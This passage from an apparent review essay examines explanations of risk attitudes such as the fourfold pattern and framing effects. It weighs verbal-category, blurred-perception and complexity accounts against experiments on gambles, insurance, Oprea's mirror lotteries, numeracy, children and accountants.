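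Bateman and colleagues also asked students who had rated one of the gambles how good or bad the $9 felt, on a scale from −4 to +4. With the 5-cent loss, 44% answered +3 or +4, compared with 9% for the plain gamble. In another group, students who liked the probability tended to rate the plain gamble highly, but how much they liked the payoffs mattered more when the gamble included the loss.

These measurements support an explanation based on feelings, but they don't rule out a verbal category. Someone who thinks of $9 as "a lot" next to 5 cents would presumably also say that it feels good. The students also reported their feelings after rating the gamble, so they may have been justifying their answers. The results rule out a fixed stand-in value for $9. They also don't fit the simplest gist, since "win some or lose some" should be less attractive than "win some or win nothing".

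In one comparison, changing the words but not the numbers in a gamble's description made a similar difference to its ratings. Bateman and colleagues told 50 students that the plain gamble offered a chance to win $9 and otherwise "win nothing", and their average rating was 9.0. Another 50 read "lose nothing" instead, and their average was 13.2. But the experimenters again supplied the words, and Bateman and colleagues attribute the difference to the more positive tone of "lose nothing".

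An earlier pilot study by the same researchers comes closer to showing categories of probability. Each of 297 students rated one gamble. The average rating was 6.4 for a 19% chance of winning and 7.9 for a 39% chance, then jumped to 12.7 for a 58% chance and rose slightly to 14.0 for a 78% chance. The students seem to have treated the chances as either "poor" or "good", with a boundary somewhere near 50%. Wubin and Ren's categories would put the jump elsewhere, because 39% and 58% are both intermediate in their scheme. The rating scale may have contributed to the jump. Its midpoint was labelled "moderately attractive", and students may have placed chances below 50% under that midpoint and chances above 50% over it.

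### Who prefers the gamble with the loss

Ellen Peters and others found in 2006 that the 5-cent effect came mainly from people with high numeracy, who also felt better about the $9 when they saw it with the loss. In *The loss‐bet paradox*, Peters, Fennema and Tiede (2018) tested 58 accountants with an average of more than 32 years of experience. Those who saw the gamble with the loss gave it an average rating of 10.5, compared with 7.4 for the plain gamble. The difference fell just short of statistical significance in this small sample. A group of 80 actuaries, who calculate financial risks for a living, also showed the effect.

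Peters and colleagues think that numerate people are more inclined to compare the two amounts, and they tested this online with 605 people. Printing the win or the loss in larger type, or mentioning the loss first, did not produce the effect in less numerate people. But when the experimenters asked how much bigger the $9 win was than the 5-cent loss, both more and less numerate people gave higher ratings. When participants described their thoughts, the more numerate were about twice as likely to mention comparing the amounts.

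The people who made the mistake had done more with the numbers, and comparing the win with the loss gave them the impression that $9 was a lot. This reverses the usual picture of substitution, in which people overlook the numbers or exchange them for a vague phrase at the start. A concept like "a big win for a tiny loss" may well have guided their rating, but it came from a calculation. In a further experiment, Peters and colleagues asked some participants to imagine what they would do with the $9. They expected this to weaken the effect among numerate people, who might compare the $9 with the price of lunch, for instance, but it did not.

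### The same risk with a name

Experiments on gambles usually state only a probability of losing money, such as 5%. Outside the laboratory, the loss has a specific cause, such as a thief taking a laptop or an airline losing a suitcase. Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues (2009), in *Exaggerated Risk*, compared the two kinds of risk. One group of students chose between a sure loss of, for example, £20 and a 1% chance of losing £400. Another group chose between paying £20 for insurance and a 1% chance of losing luggage worth £400. Each student made hundreds of such choices, with stated probabilities from 1% to 99%.

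Kusev and colleagues fitted a weighting curve with two parameters:

w(p) = h·p^c / (h·p^c + (1 − p)^c)

Here c controls how far the curve bends, and h raises or lowers the whole curve. The average c was about the same in both groups, at 0.72 for the gambles and 0.69 for the insurance, but the average h was 0.79 for the gambles and 1.60 for the insurance. These averages give the following weights.

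| Stated chance of the loss | Weight in a plain gamble | Weight in an insurance choice |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| 90% | 0.79 | 0.88 |

An even chance of losing £400 thus counted as a loss of about £176 in a gamble and £246 in an insurance choice. This changed the fourfold pattern for likely losses, where most choices about gambles were risk-seeking, as usual, but most choices about insurance remained risk-averse. The 15 students in the insurance group gave similar answers 90 days later, and the difference reappeared with 65 other students who made choices about gambles or burglary insurance. For gains, it made no significant difference whether the money was a prize or an insurance rebate.

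People may like insurance because they see it as a prudent investment, or they may buy it because the misfortune seems common. To test the second explanation, Kusev and colleagues had 84 students rate how often various misfortunes happen, based on any cases that came to mind. They then gave each of 90 other students one of three types of choice: insurance against misfortunes that seemed common, insurance against those that seemed rare, or plain gambles. The possible loss was always £680. Overall, 59% of choices were risk-averse for the common misfortunes, compared with 40% for the rare ones and 32% for the gambles. The difference between rare misfortunes and gambles was not statistically significant, so the word "insurance" cannot be the main cause.

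Kusev and colleagues conclude that memories of an event "leak" into decisions even when the probability is stated. Misfortunes that seem common may differ from rare ones in other ways, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 75 students in Tokyo. When the Japanese and British students disagreed about how common a misfortune was, the group that thought it more common tended to value insurance against it more highly (r = 0.62).

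Feelings could still affect these choices. The misfortunes that the British students rated as common also seemed riskier to them, and a person who easily recalls a burglary may also recall being afraid. Kusev and colleagues did not measure fear during the choices. The students also used the stated probabilities. In the Tokyo experiment, these accounted for 86% of the variation in how much people valued insurance, while the judged frequency of the event accounted for only 6%.

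Kusev and colleagues found that people were keener to insure against a misfortune they think of as common than against one they think of as rare, even when the stated probability was the same. These results fit better with the idea that people adjust the stated number towards what they remember than with the idea that they replace it with a verbal category. Verbal categories could explain the difference only if people sort the same percentage differently for different events, as in Reyna's example of rain and heart attacks. But then a 5% chance should seem small for a common misfortune and large for a rare one, so people should be keener to insure against the rare one.

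## Experiments that test explanations without verbal categories

Several explanations of the fourfold pattern don't involve words. One is that people shift a stated probability towards what they remember. If any of these explanations is right, a person may overvalue a 5% chance of $100 without thinking of it as "a small chance".

### Blurred amounts

People who glance at a cloud of dots can estimate how many there are without counting. Their errors grow roughly in proportion to the number of dots, so telling 100 dots from 120 is about as hard as telling 50 from 60. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021) propose in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* that people's sense of a sum of money is imprecise in the same way. People read "$20" correctly, but the impression of its size that they use when deciding varies from one occasion to the next.

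In their model, each number n produces an internal signal r:

r = log n + e

Here e is a random error whose typical size is the same for every number. Equal distances on a logarithmic scale are equal ratios, so 100 and 120 are as easy to confuse as 50 and 60. Because the signal is unreliable, the person's best guess about the amount lies between the signal and the amounts typical in that setting, and a noisier signal gets less weight. Finally, the person chooses the option with the higher expected value according to these guesses.

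Suppose that $10 is typical and that the signal gets a weight of 0.75, both values invented for this example. If the signal for an amount x happens to be accurate, the best guess is

10 × (x/10)^0.75

The person is offered a certain $10 or a 50% chance of $20. Their guess for the $10 is $10, but their guess for the $20 is 10 × 2^0.75, or $16.80. Half of that is $8.40, so they take the certain $10, although they care only about expected value and have not distorted the 50%. The prize would have to be $25.20 for the options to look equally good. On other occasions the random errors push the guesses up or down, and the same person may gamble.

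The ratio is the same for any stake, so an even chance has to pay $2.52 to match a certain $1. This helps explain why people are cautious even about tiny gambles, which has long been a puzzle. Economists often explain caution by assuming that an extra dollar matters less to a richer person, which predicts almost no caution about tiny gambles because a few dollars hardly change anyone's wealth. Blurring also applies to losses. A loss of $20 shrinks to $16.80 in the person's mind, so an even chance of it looks better than a certain loss of $10.

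To test the model, Khaw and colleagues had people choose between a simple gamble and a guaranteed amount, repeating each choice many times in random order. People whose choices were more random also tended to be more risk-averse. The model predicts this link because it attributes both to the same blur. A 2018 replication by Garcia and others found the same link, and both tendencies also tended to be stronger in people who judged numbers less precisely in a separate test. An explanation based on fixed stand-in values would not predict these results, since a person who always replaces 90% with 0.75 could be perfectly consistent and still very risk-averse.

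Blurred amounts alone cannot produce the whole fourfold pattern. With the same invented values, the guess for a prize of $100 is $56.20, and a 5% chance of it is worth $2.80. The guess for a certain $5 is $5.95, so the person should take the $5, but Tversky and Kahneman's students preferred the gamble. The probabilities must also be blurred to produce risk seeking for unlikely gains. A follow-up by Khaw, Li and Woodford uses mental noise to explain every departure from risk neutrality in people's bids, including the changes between likely and unlikely outcomes and between gains and losses.

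### Blurred probabilities

Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, so guesses about them behave differently from guesses about money. One common model uses log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). On this scale 5% is −2.94, 50% is 0 and 95% is 2.94. If a person regards 50% as typical and gives the signal a weight of 0.6 (again an invented value), 5% becomes −1.77, or a probability of 15%, and 95% becomes 85%. A 5% chance of $100 is then worth $15 and a 95% chance is worth $85, compared with the students' medians of $14 and $78.

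Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function*, show that blurring can distort a probability in three ways. The limits of the scale push guesses towards the middle, because a person who sees 1% can overestimate it by a lot but can't underestimate it by much. Guesses also move towards whichever probabilities are common. Finally, uneven precision biases guesses. If people distinguish probabilities more finely near zero than in the middle, a signal around 5% could come from a wide range of higher probabilities but only a narrow range of lower ones, so the best guess is too high. The same effect makes guesses too low near certainty.

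Tong and colleagues studied how precision varies along the scale, using data from 86 people who had judged what percentage of the dots in a display were a certain colour. They compared models that fixed the precision in advance with one that estimated it freely at every point. The free model fitted best, even though they penalised it as if it had 403 adjustable parameters. The estimated precision was high near 0 and 100% and low in between. A model with equal precision everywhere did worse, and it predicts large distortions at the ends of the scale, where the usual weighting curve has none.

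They found the same shape in prices for lotteries and in choices between gambles. Their model was better than a fixed weighting curve at predicting data it had not been fitted to. In a new experiment with dots, two ranges of percentages came up especially often. The probabilities people treated as typical shifted to match those ranges, while the pattern of precision stayed the same.

These results make blurring a serious alternative to categories, because one mechanism can account for judgments of both dots and gambles. They don't rule out small steps, though, because the method smooths its estimated curves and would turn any steps into a gradual slope. A model that can adjust both precision and typical values at every point is also very flexible, although its success with new data suggests that it captures a real pattern.

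### The same boxes without the risk

A gamble can also be hard to value because of the effort involved. *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) argues that people avoid this effort by using shortcuts, and that the resulting mistakes look like attitudes to risk. To test this, Oprea removed the risk from gambles and left everything else on the screen unchanged.

The main experiment had 184 online participants, who valued sets of 100 boxes. One set had 90 boxes containing $25 and 10 empty ones. In the lottery version, participants would receive the contents of one random box, so the set was a 90% chance of $25. In the "mirror" version, they would receive the total in all the boxes divided by 100, which is $22.50 for certain, so any other valuation of the mirror is a mistake. Other sets had 10, 25, 50 or 75 boxes with $25, and matching sets had losses instead of gains.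 Each participant valued all the lotteries in one block and all the mirrors in another, with the two blocks in random order. They valued each set by choosing between it and sure amounts that rose in $1 steps.

Oprea estimates that the fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries. The typical person valued a lottery and its mirror equally. People who made larger errors on the mirrors also tended to show a stronger pattern in the lotteries. The correlation was 0.62 on a measure that included loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains. If attitudes to risk caused these patterns, everyone should have shown them in the lotteries and not in the mirrors, but only 14% of participants did.

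Difficult arithmetic doesn't seem to explain these results, since using 4 boxes instead of 100 changed little. When 113 students did the experiment for five times the money, the fourfold pattern was weaker in both versions and 82% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries. Replacing the list of sure amounts with a different way of asking for a price affected valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did.

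The mirrors are a problem for fuzzy-trace theory if people understood them. A mirror with 90 full boxes always pays something, so the contrast between "some money" and "some money or no money" can't make people undervalue it. Fear of losing and hope of winning can't explain the errors either.

Sorting numbers into categories could still explain the results. A person may think of 10 full boxes out of 100 as "a small share of a lot of money" and give that share the same stand-in value with or without risk. Sorting would then be one of the shortcuts people take to save effort. Oprea mentions several other candidates, including imprecise perception of numbers and Stewart's decision by sampling, and leaves open which of them people use.

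### Did people understand the mirrors?

Before valuing the boxes, participants answered four questions about each payment rule. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed pooled data from Oprea's experiments and found that 75% of participants had made at least one mistake on these questions. The other 25% mostly valued mirrors at their expected value, but their lottery valuations followed the usual pattern. Banki and colleagues conclude that lotteries and mirrors had looked alike because the experiment was confusing.

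Some participants may have taken the mirrors for lotteries, and others may have answered carelessly. On the blog Data Colada, Uri Simonsohn explains how careless answers can produce the fourfold pattern. A mirror with 10 full boxes is worth $2.50, near the bottom of a list that goes up to $25, so a person who picks a row at random will probably overvalue it. The same person will probably undervalue a mirror with 90 full boxes. Carelessness or confusion seems to have been common. About 21% of participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing 10% of $25 above 90% of $25, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. Even among those who had answered every question correctly, the figure was 12.4%.

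Oprea (2025) responds in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu* that the questions were meant to teach the rules, and that participants had to correct each mistake before going on. The share who made mistakes about the mirror rule fell by more than half between the first question and the last. Only about 10% consistently answered as if the mirrors were lotteries. Oprea also shows that average valuations of mirrors follow the fourfold pattern even among participants who made no mistakes on the questions.

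Simonsohn and Oprea disagree partly about whether to use averages or medians. Simonsohn (2025), in *“Complexity” 2*, defends the median because a few very high answers can pull up an average. When 10 boxes contained $25, only 29% of the answers were above the average. Oprea, in *Reply to Data Colada*, objects that the median hides how lopsided the mistakes were, since people were about three times as likely to err in the direction of the usual pattern as in the other.

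Random answers would also err mostly in the predicted direction. Someone who picks any value between $0 and $25 with equal likelihood will err that way 90% of the time for sets with 10 or 90 full boxes, and 75% of the time for sets with 25 or 75. That is nearly five errors in the predicted direction for every one in the other, so a ratio of three to one doesn't rule out carelessness. Careless people would also make similar errors on lotteries and mirrors, which could explain much of the correlation between the two.

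Direct choices avoid this difficulty because random answers push the results towards 50% instead of towards the fourfold pattern. Oprea cites a 2023 experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which people chose between mirrors almost exactly as they chose between lotteries. But George Wu, one of the critics, found large differences. People in his experiment took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones when the options were lotteries, but not when they were mirrors.

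In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) ran much larger experiments with direct choices. People chose between a plainly stated amount and a chance of $30. The stated amount was $1 above the gamble's expected value in half the choices and $1 below it in the others, so someone who maximised expected value would take it 50% of the time. In the risk-free versions, the apparent gamble paid its expected value for certain.

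| Experiment | Took the plain amount, real gambles | Took the plain amount, risk-free versions |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, people described the payoffs after all their choices | 76% | 64% |
| Main experiment, people described the payoffs before each choice | 74% | 55% |
| Oprea's payment rule | 78% | 60% |
| Oprea's payment rule, with a reminder that there was no risk | 76% | 53% |
| Oprea's payment rule, people with no comprehension errors | 81% | 49% |

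People were about equally cautious about real gambles in every condition. In the risk-free versions, the apparent caution almost disappeared when people understood the task. When participants in the main experiment described the payoffs before choosing, some described a fixed payment as uncertain. In those cases, they took the plain amount 71% of the time, about as often as with real gambles. With the reminder, people still made the wrong risk-free choice 27% of the time, but their errors hardly favoured either option.

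This is strong evidence that confusion produced much of the apparent risk aversion in the risk-free versions. However, Bernheim and colleagues tested general caution about small gambles and the change in preference when both chances shrink by the same factor. They didn't test the fourfold pattern, so people who understand the risk-free versions may still overvalue 10% of $25.

Researchers also dispute whether risk itself makes a choice difficult. Bernheim and colleagues asked people why they were not fully confident in their choices, and the most common reason was that they couldn't know what they would get. This could mean that they were unsure about the outcome but not about their decision. Enke and Graeber (2026), in *A Note on “When Are Decisions Improvable?”*, repeated the survey with 206 people and added a question to check this. In 74% of the cases where people gave the uncertain outcome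 as their main reason, they said it made it hard to know which option was best. A lottery may therefore be more complex than its mirror, in which case comparing the two would understate the role of complexity.

### Amounts that look like percentages

A probability cannot exceed 100%, while a sum of money usually has no upper limit. Müller-Trede, Sher and McKenzie, in *When Payoffs Look Like Probabilities* (2018), suspected that this difference helps explain why the usual curves for money and probability have different shapes. People may notice a change more when it is near the end of a scale. If so, stating amounts as percentages should make the curve for money steep near the top, like the one for probabilities.

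In the first experiment, 145 students imagined a pot of $3,100 and chose between a 20% chance of $2,976 and a 25% chance of $2,170. When the prizes were stated in dollars, 51% of students chose the gamble with the higher chance of winning. When the same prizes were stated as 96% and 70% of the pot, only 25% did. Both groups could see how much was in the pot.

Another 472 students each made ten choices from a set with a wide range of prizes and probabilities. Müller-Trede and colleagues estimated how much the students valued each prize, without assuming a particular shape for the curve relating prize to value. For prizes in dollars, each increase added less value than the one before. For prizes in percentages, the curve flattened at first and then became steeper again near 100%. The estimates assume the usual weighting of probabilities, and without that assumption both curves bend less.

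In a third experiment, every prize was a percentage of the pot. When people chose between a 39% chance of winning 11% of the pot and a 35% chance of winning 14%, 58% chose the more likely prize. When both prizes were seven times as large, at 77% and 98% of the pot, only 30% did. Similar reversals occur with probabilities, as in Leland's examples with $3,000 and $6,000.

If every amount has one fixed category, none of this should happen, because $2,976 is the same amount whether it is shown in dollars or as a percentage. But the format may change which words come to mind. In dollars, both prizes are "a lot of money", so people may choose the better chance. As percentages, one is "nearly all of the pot" and the other is "most of it", which makes the larger prize stand out. Greater sensitivity near the end of the scale would produce the same result. Müller-Trede and colleagues didn't ask the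 students how they would describe the prizes.

They also tried the reverse, stating a probability as a number without an obvious maximum. Each of 303 students rated one gamble from 1 to 9. The chance of winning was stated either as the percentage of marbles in an urn that were winning ones or as the number of winning marbles out of 1,373.

| Gamble | Average rating, percentage | Average rating, number of marbles |
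|---|---|---|
| 94% (1,291 marbles) to win $15 | 8.2 | 7.6 |
| 82% (1,126 marbles) to win $21 | 7.3 | 7.5 |

The better chance made a clear difference only when the students saw percentages. This is hard to reconcile with Wubin and Ren's theory, in which 82% and 94% are both "large" and the gamble with the bigger prize should be more attractive. A theory with a separate category for "almost certain" could explain the ratings for percentages, but only with the added assumption that 1,291 marbles out of 1,373 doesn't bring that phrase to mind.

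The form of the numbers also affects framing. In a version of the disease problem, 974 online participants chose between two programmes to rescue a village of 600 people from a disaster. With the usual numbers, 69% chose the certain option for gains and 37% for losses, which is the usual framing effect. With percentages, such as "33% of the inhabitants will be saved", the figures were 65% and 52%. Both versions contrast saving some people with saving none, so fuzzy-trace theory doesn't readily explain why the effect shrank by more than half.

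The $3,100 pot and the 1,373 marbles made it hard to convert one form into the other, so Müller-Trede and colleagues repeated the first experiment with pots of $1,000 and $100, where converting 96% into dollars takes no effort. The effects were less robust but didn't disappear. People apparently work with numbers in the form they see, which is further evidence against a fixed table that matches each amount to a concept.

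### Telling the explanations apart

An experimenter could ask one person to value a $100 gamble many times at each percentage chance of winning from, say, 25% to 45%. Fixed categories, unlike blurring, imply that the person's valuations would jump between some neighboring percentages.

Smaller jumps take more answers to detect. If a person's answers to the same gamble have a standard deviation of $15, detecting a jump of $20, which Wubin and Ren's numbers imply at 35%, would take at least five answers on each side of the boundary. Tee and Taylor found 16 steps when people judged coloured wheels by eye. Each of those steps would be worth only $6.25, and detecting one with stated percentages would take almost 50 answers on each side.

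Rounding can also create jumps in people's answers. Someone who answers only in multiples of $10 will seem to put several neighbouring percentages in one category. Changing the prize from $100 to $70 would help to reveal such rounding, because a boundary between "small" and "medium" chances should stay at the same percentage, while jumps caused by rounding should move.

Another test is where people's answers are most inconsistent. If a person uses fixed categories, their answers should vary most near a boundary. With a boundary at 35%, for example, 34% might seem small one day and medium the next. If probabilities are blurred in the way Tong and colleagues describe, inconsistency should be greatest across the middle of the scale and fall towards both ends. Enke and Graeber analysed 948 problems in which people chose several times between the same gamble and sure amount, and found more inconsistency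 when the probability was towards the middle. That fits blurring better than a single boundary at 35%. But the analysis combined many people, and if their boundaries were in different places, averaging their answers would also produce a smooth rise and fall in inconsistency.

Experimenters could also change which probabilities people are used to. After many gambles with chances of 1% or 2%, a 5% chance should get more weight under decision by sampling, the same weight under fixed stand-in values, and less weight under blurring. Under blurring, people's guesses move towards typical values, which are now lower. In the dots experiment by Tong and colleagues, guesses moved towards the common percentages, which suggests that the weight would fall, at least when people judge by eye.

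Khaw and colleagues cite a similar result for amounts of money. In a 2019 study by Frydman and Jin, choices became less random when the payoffs covered a narrower range. People could apparently distinguish amounts more finely when they had fewer to deal with. If people used fixed categories, their choices should instead become more random, since most amounts in a narrow range would fall into the same category and be harder to tell apart. Categories that adapt to the range would avoid this problem.

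The most direct test of the role of words would be to teach one group separate names for chances of 1–3%, 4–6% and 7–10%, and give another group the same practice with the numbers but no names. If people decide by verbal category, the first group's valuations should develop new jumps at 3% and 6%. Explanations based on blurring or complexity don't predict jumps there. Experimenters could also have people repeat a meaningless phrase aloud while they choose, which makes it harder to use words silently. The control group would need a task that takes as much mental effort but doesn't involve speech, because effort may affect choices in other ways. Khaw and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which people given an additional mental task became more risk-averse, and either a blurrier impression or greater reliance on categories could explain that.

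Time pressure raises the same difficulty if researchers look only at whether people become more or less cautious. They can learn more from how valuations change across different probabilities. Someone who falls back on "a small chance" when hurried should start valuing 1% and 10% chances equally, while keeping a clear gap between small and medium chances. If hurrying only makes judgments less precise, all valuations should drift towards the middle and any gaps between them should become less clear.

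Practice may weaken the fourfold pattern under every explanation, because people learn to calculate, to judge more precisely or to sort probabilities into finer categories. Oprea cites studies in which probability weighting and the Allais paradox faded with experience. A better experiment would give people practice and feedback only on 5% chances, then test them on other probabilities. A person who learns a new stand-in value for "a small chance" should apply it equally to 2% and 8%, and not at all to probabilities outside that category. If practice instead makes an imprecise impression of the probability more accurate, the improvement should be greatest at 5% and shrink gradually for probabilities further away.

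## Comparisons between people: numeracy, age and expertise

If risk attitudes come from categories such as "a small chance" or "some money", people who rely more on these categories and less on the stated numbers should show a stronger fourfold pattern and stronger framing effects. Fuzzy-trace theory treats reliance on gist as an ability that grows with age and experience. It therefore predicts nearly the opposite of the obvious guess that children and people with low numeracy rely on categories most.

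### Children who go by the amounts

Reyna and Ellis (1994), in *Fuzzy-Trace Theory and Framing Effects in Children's Risky Decision Making*, compared preschoolers, second graders and fifth graders. According to UBC Sauder's description of the game, *Reyna & Ellis Risk Task*, players make nine choices about gains and nine about losses. The sure option is a transparent bag, so a child can see how many prizes it holds, and the gamble is a wooden spinner.

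The younger children showed no framing effect, but they can't have been choosing at random, since the number of prizes affected their choices. The older children treated different amounts more alike, avoided risk for gains and sought it for losses. Children of 5 to 7 can already pick the option with the higher expected value, according to *Developmental risk sensitivity theory*.

A bias that grows with age is hard to explain if biases come from primitive thinking. Dual-process theories, in which slower reasoning can correct quick intuition, suggest that the bias should shrink as children learn to calculate. A defender could reply that a quick intuition may still depend on learning. For example, nobody can judge Tom W. by his resemblance to a typical student without knowing the stereotype, so a preschooler would not make that error. But the defender would then have to give up the idea that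 biases are what remains when reasoning is missing.

Studies disagree about how framing effects change with age. Levin, Bossard and colleagues (2014), in *The combined role of task, child's age and individual differences*, cite a gambling experiment by Schlottmann and Tring in which children as young as 5 showed a framing effect, and work by Toplak, West and Stanovich in which performance on a set of reasoning tasks, including resistance to framing, improved with age. Levin and colleagues think that differences between the tasks explain much of the disagreement.

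### Fitting models to different ages

Huizenga and colleagues (2023) compared formal models of framing in people from childhood to adulthood. In one of their problems, a person starts with 30 and can either keep 6 for certain or take a 20% chance of keeping everything. Other problems pair a starting amount of 15 with a 40% chance, or 10 with a 60% chance, and the sure amount is always 6. The loss versions describe the same sure option as losing 24, 9 or 4.

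Whether options were worded as gains or losses made little difference to the youngest groups' choices. The difference grew gradually with age, and adults gambled more for losses than for gains. In a commentary on the work, Reyna reports that a hybrid model combining gist with the probability of a gain explained most individuals' preferences. In this model, the framing effect grows as that probability rises. This is consistent with Gosling and Moutier's experiment, in which a 70% chance produced a framing effect and a 30% chance did not.

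The hybrid model supports gist only in part, because it depends on the size of the chance as well as the contrast between "some" and "none". It also can't show whether people used the percentage or a phrase such as "a good chance". The amounts may have contributed too, because the sure loss shrank from 24 to 4 as the chance of keeping everything rose from 20% to 60%.

Reyna welcomes the comparison but objects that a model can fit a pattern without explaining it. The hybrid model takes the framing effect from fuzzy-trace theory and the effect of probability from the data. Prospect theory can describe each age group with its own curves, but it doesn't explain why the curves change. If the curves reflect how people perceive quantities, they imply that adults do so less accurately than children, which contradicts research on how a sense of number develops. Explanations based on blurred amounts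 face a similar difficulty, because a sharper sense of number should make the framing effect smaller.

### Autistic people

Fuzzy-trace theory could also explain smaller framing effects in autistic people, if they attend more to exact details than to overall meaning. *People With Autism Spectrum Conditions Make More Consistent Decisions* reports that autistic participants were also less likely than others to reverse their preferences in response to the other items in a set, perhaps because they judged each option or attribute separately.

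But reduced framing effects in autistic people have other possible explanations. Shah, Catmur and Bird (2016), in *Emotional decision-making in autism spectrum disorder*, cite an earlier report that attributed them to a weaker influence of emotion. They add that emotional difficulties in autistic people may come from alexithymia, difficulty recognising one's own feelings, which sometimes accompanies autism. *Highly logical and non-emotional decisions in both risky and social contexts* emphasises deliberate reasoning instead. A smaller framing effect fits all of these explanations, so it is weak evidence about categories.

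### Accountants

Certified public accountants have to pass mathematics examinations and learn about expected value during training. Reyna and colleagues, whose study also supplied the students' Allais choices, tested 259 accountants who had worked in the profession for an average of 11 years. Each participant received one framing problem about a disease and one about business, one framed as gains and the other as losses. The instructions stressed that all amounts and probabilities were exact, which should have discouraged people from reading "200" as "at least 200".

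| Problem | Students taking the riskier option | Accountants taking the riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| Framing, gains | 30% | 42% |
| Framing, losses | 65% | 78% |
| Allais, first choice | 54% | 55% |
| Allais, second choice | 90% | 85% |

The accountants took more risks than the students in the framing problems, but the wording changed both groups' choices by about the same amount (36 percentage points for the accountants and 35 for the students). Framing effects were slightly smaller in the business problem than in the disease problem, but this was equally true of both groups, so the accountants' expertise did not make them less susceptible to framing in the business problem.

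Reyna and colleagues also gave everyone the cognitive reflection test, three puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10. The framing effect was 19 percentage points among students who solved none of the puzzles and 44 among those who solved all three. The accountants showed no steady trend, with effects of 33, 30, 56 and 25 points as their scores rose.

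The framing problems are a poor test of calculation because their options have equal expected values, so an accountant who worked these out would still need another reason to choose. The Allais problems are more informative because the riskier option has the higher expected value in both. People who solved all three puzzles chose that option more often in both problems, so they apparently made some use of the numbers. But the difference between the two problems in how often people chose it did not shrink detectably as puzzle scores rose.

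Reyna and colleagues conclude that experts show these effects because they rely mainly on gist, not because they lack numeracy or reflection. The study is good evidence against lack of skill as the main cause, although it did not test numeracy directly in the accountants, who scored no higher than the students on the puzzles. It is weaker evidence for gist, because someone excellent at arithmetic could show both effects if their preferences followed Tversky and Kahneman's curves.

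### Numeracy in the general public

Fitz, Stecuła and colleagues (2024), in *Objective numeracy exacerbates framing effects from decision-making under political risk*, found larger framing effects among more numerate people. During the debt-ceiling negotiations of May 2023, they asked 2,813 American adults to imagine that a deal would affect 6 million jobs. They took the options from the disease problem, replacing lives with jobs.

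Fitz and colleagues divided people by their scores on an 11-question numeracy test and adjusted for education, income, personality and other differences. Their estimates imply that 28% of the more numerate would gamble when the problem was about preserving jobs and 63% when it was about losing them. For the less numerate, the figures were 37% and 56%. The change in wording raised the share who would gamble by 35 percentage points among the more numerate and 19 among the less numerate.

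*Individual differences in competent consumer choice* summarizes the research on numeracy in the opposite way, concluding that highly numerate people are less influenced by how numbers are framed. The disagreement may come from different kinds of framing. Levin and colleagues distinguish choices between gambles from judgments of a single attribute, such as judgments of ground beef described as "75% lean" or "25% fat". A numerate person can easily convert one description of the beef into the other. In the jobs problem, they can use the same skill to work out that the options are equal on average, but this leaves the choice open.

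### More accurate numbers, more paradoxes

Schley and Peters (2014), in *Assessing “Economic Value”*, examined how accurately people translate written numbers into a sense of size. Participants marked the positions of 11 numbers, from 0.1 to 925, on a line from 0 to 1,000, according to *Estimating everyday risk*. In a sample of about 76 people, the more numerate placed the numbers more accurately. This accuracy also accounted for the link between numeracy and how quickly extra money loses value as the amount grows, since numeracy had no significant effect of its own once the analysis included accuracy.

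Across their three studies, Schley and Peters found that inexact translation helped explain why numeracy was related to how people valued money and to their risky choices. So people who are good with numbers seem to treat amounts closer to face value. However, in *Divergence and Convergence of Risky Decision Making Across Prospective Gains and Losses*, numeracy did not correlate significantly with risk premiums, the expected value people give up to avoid risk (r = 0.11 for gains and −0.16 for losses). More numerate people did use expected values more (r = 0.27 and 0.23).

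Millroth, Nilsson and Juslin (2019), in *The decision paradoxes motivating Prospect Theory*, found that more numerate people showed more of the paradoxes that led to prospect theory. They would be expected to show fewer if numerate people use numbers more accurately. The researchers repeated 16 of Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 problems online with Americans, 346 of whom answered all the problems and 1,287 just one each. All the choices were hypothetical. Participants also took a four-question numeracy test.

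The problems test for nine paradoxes, which are patterns of choice that conflict with expected utility theory. In one, people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Prospect theory explains six by how people weight probabilities and three by how they value gains and losses. The table shows the average share of people who displayed each kind.

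| Numeracy questions answered correctly | Number of people | Paradoxes of probability | Paradoxes of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 38% | 20% |
| 1 | 99 | 47% | 27% |
| 2 | 75 | 51% | 21% |
| 3 | 24 | 52% | 30% |
| 4 | 8 | 73% | 17% |

The 73% figure comes from only eight people, but the rise from 38% to 51% is based on 304. The value paradoxes show no clear trend. No participant displayed all nine paradoxes, and more than half displayed three or fewer.

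One pair of problems bears directly on the fourfold pattern. In 1979, 72% of participants preferred a 0.1% chance of $5,000 to a certain $5, but only 35% did in the replication. When the amounts were losses, 17% gambled in 1979 and 25% in the replication. Most people in the replication therefore chose the certain option in both problems, and numeracy had no detectable effect on these choices. The contrast between "some" and "none" would explain why most people took the $5, but it also predicts that they would gamble to avoid losing $5, which most did not.

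### Can both findings be right?

The less numerate participants showed fewer paradoxes because they tended to take the safer option in both problems of a pair. Expected utility theory allows this, so they looked more rational without necessarily calculating anything. Millroth and colleagues suggest that they followed a simple rule of avoiding the worst outcome or taking the option that makes it less likely. They note that most evidence that less numerate people distort probabilities more comes from pricing gambles, and this rule can't produce a price. People could therefore distort probabilities when pricing gambles but choose cautiously between them. This is plausible, although Schley and Peters also studied choices.

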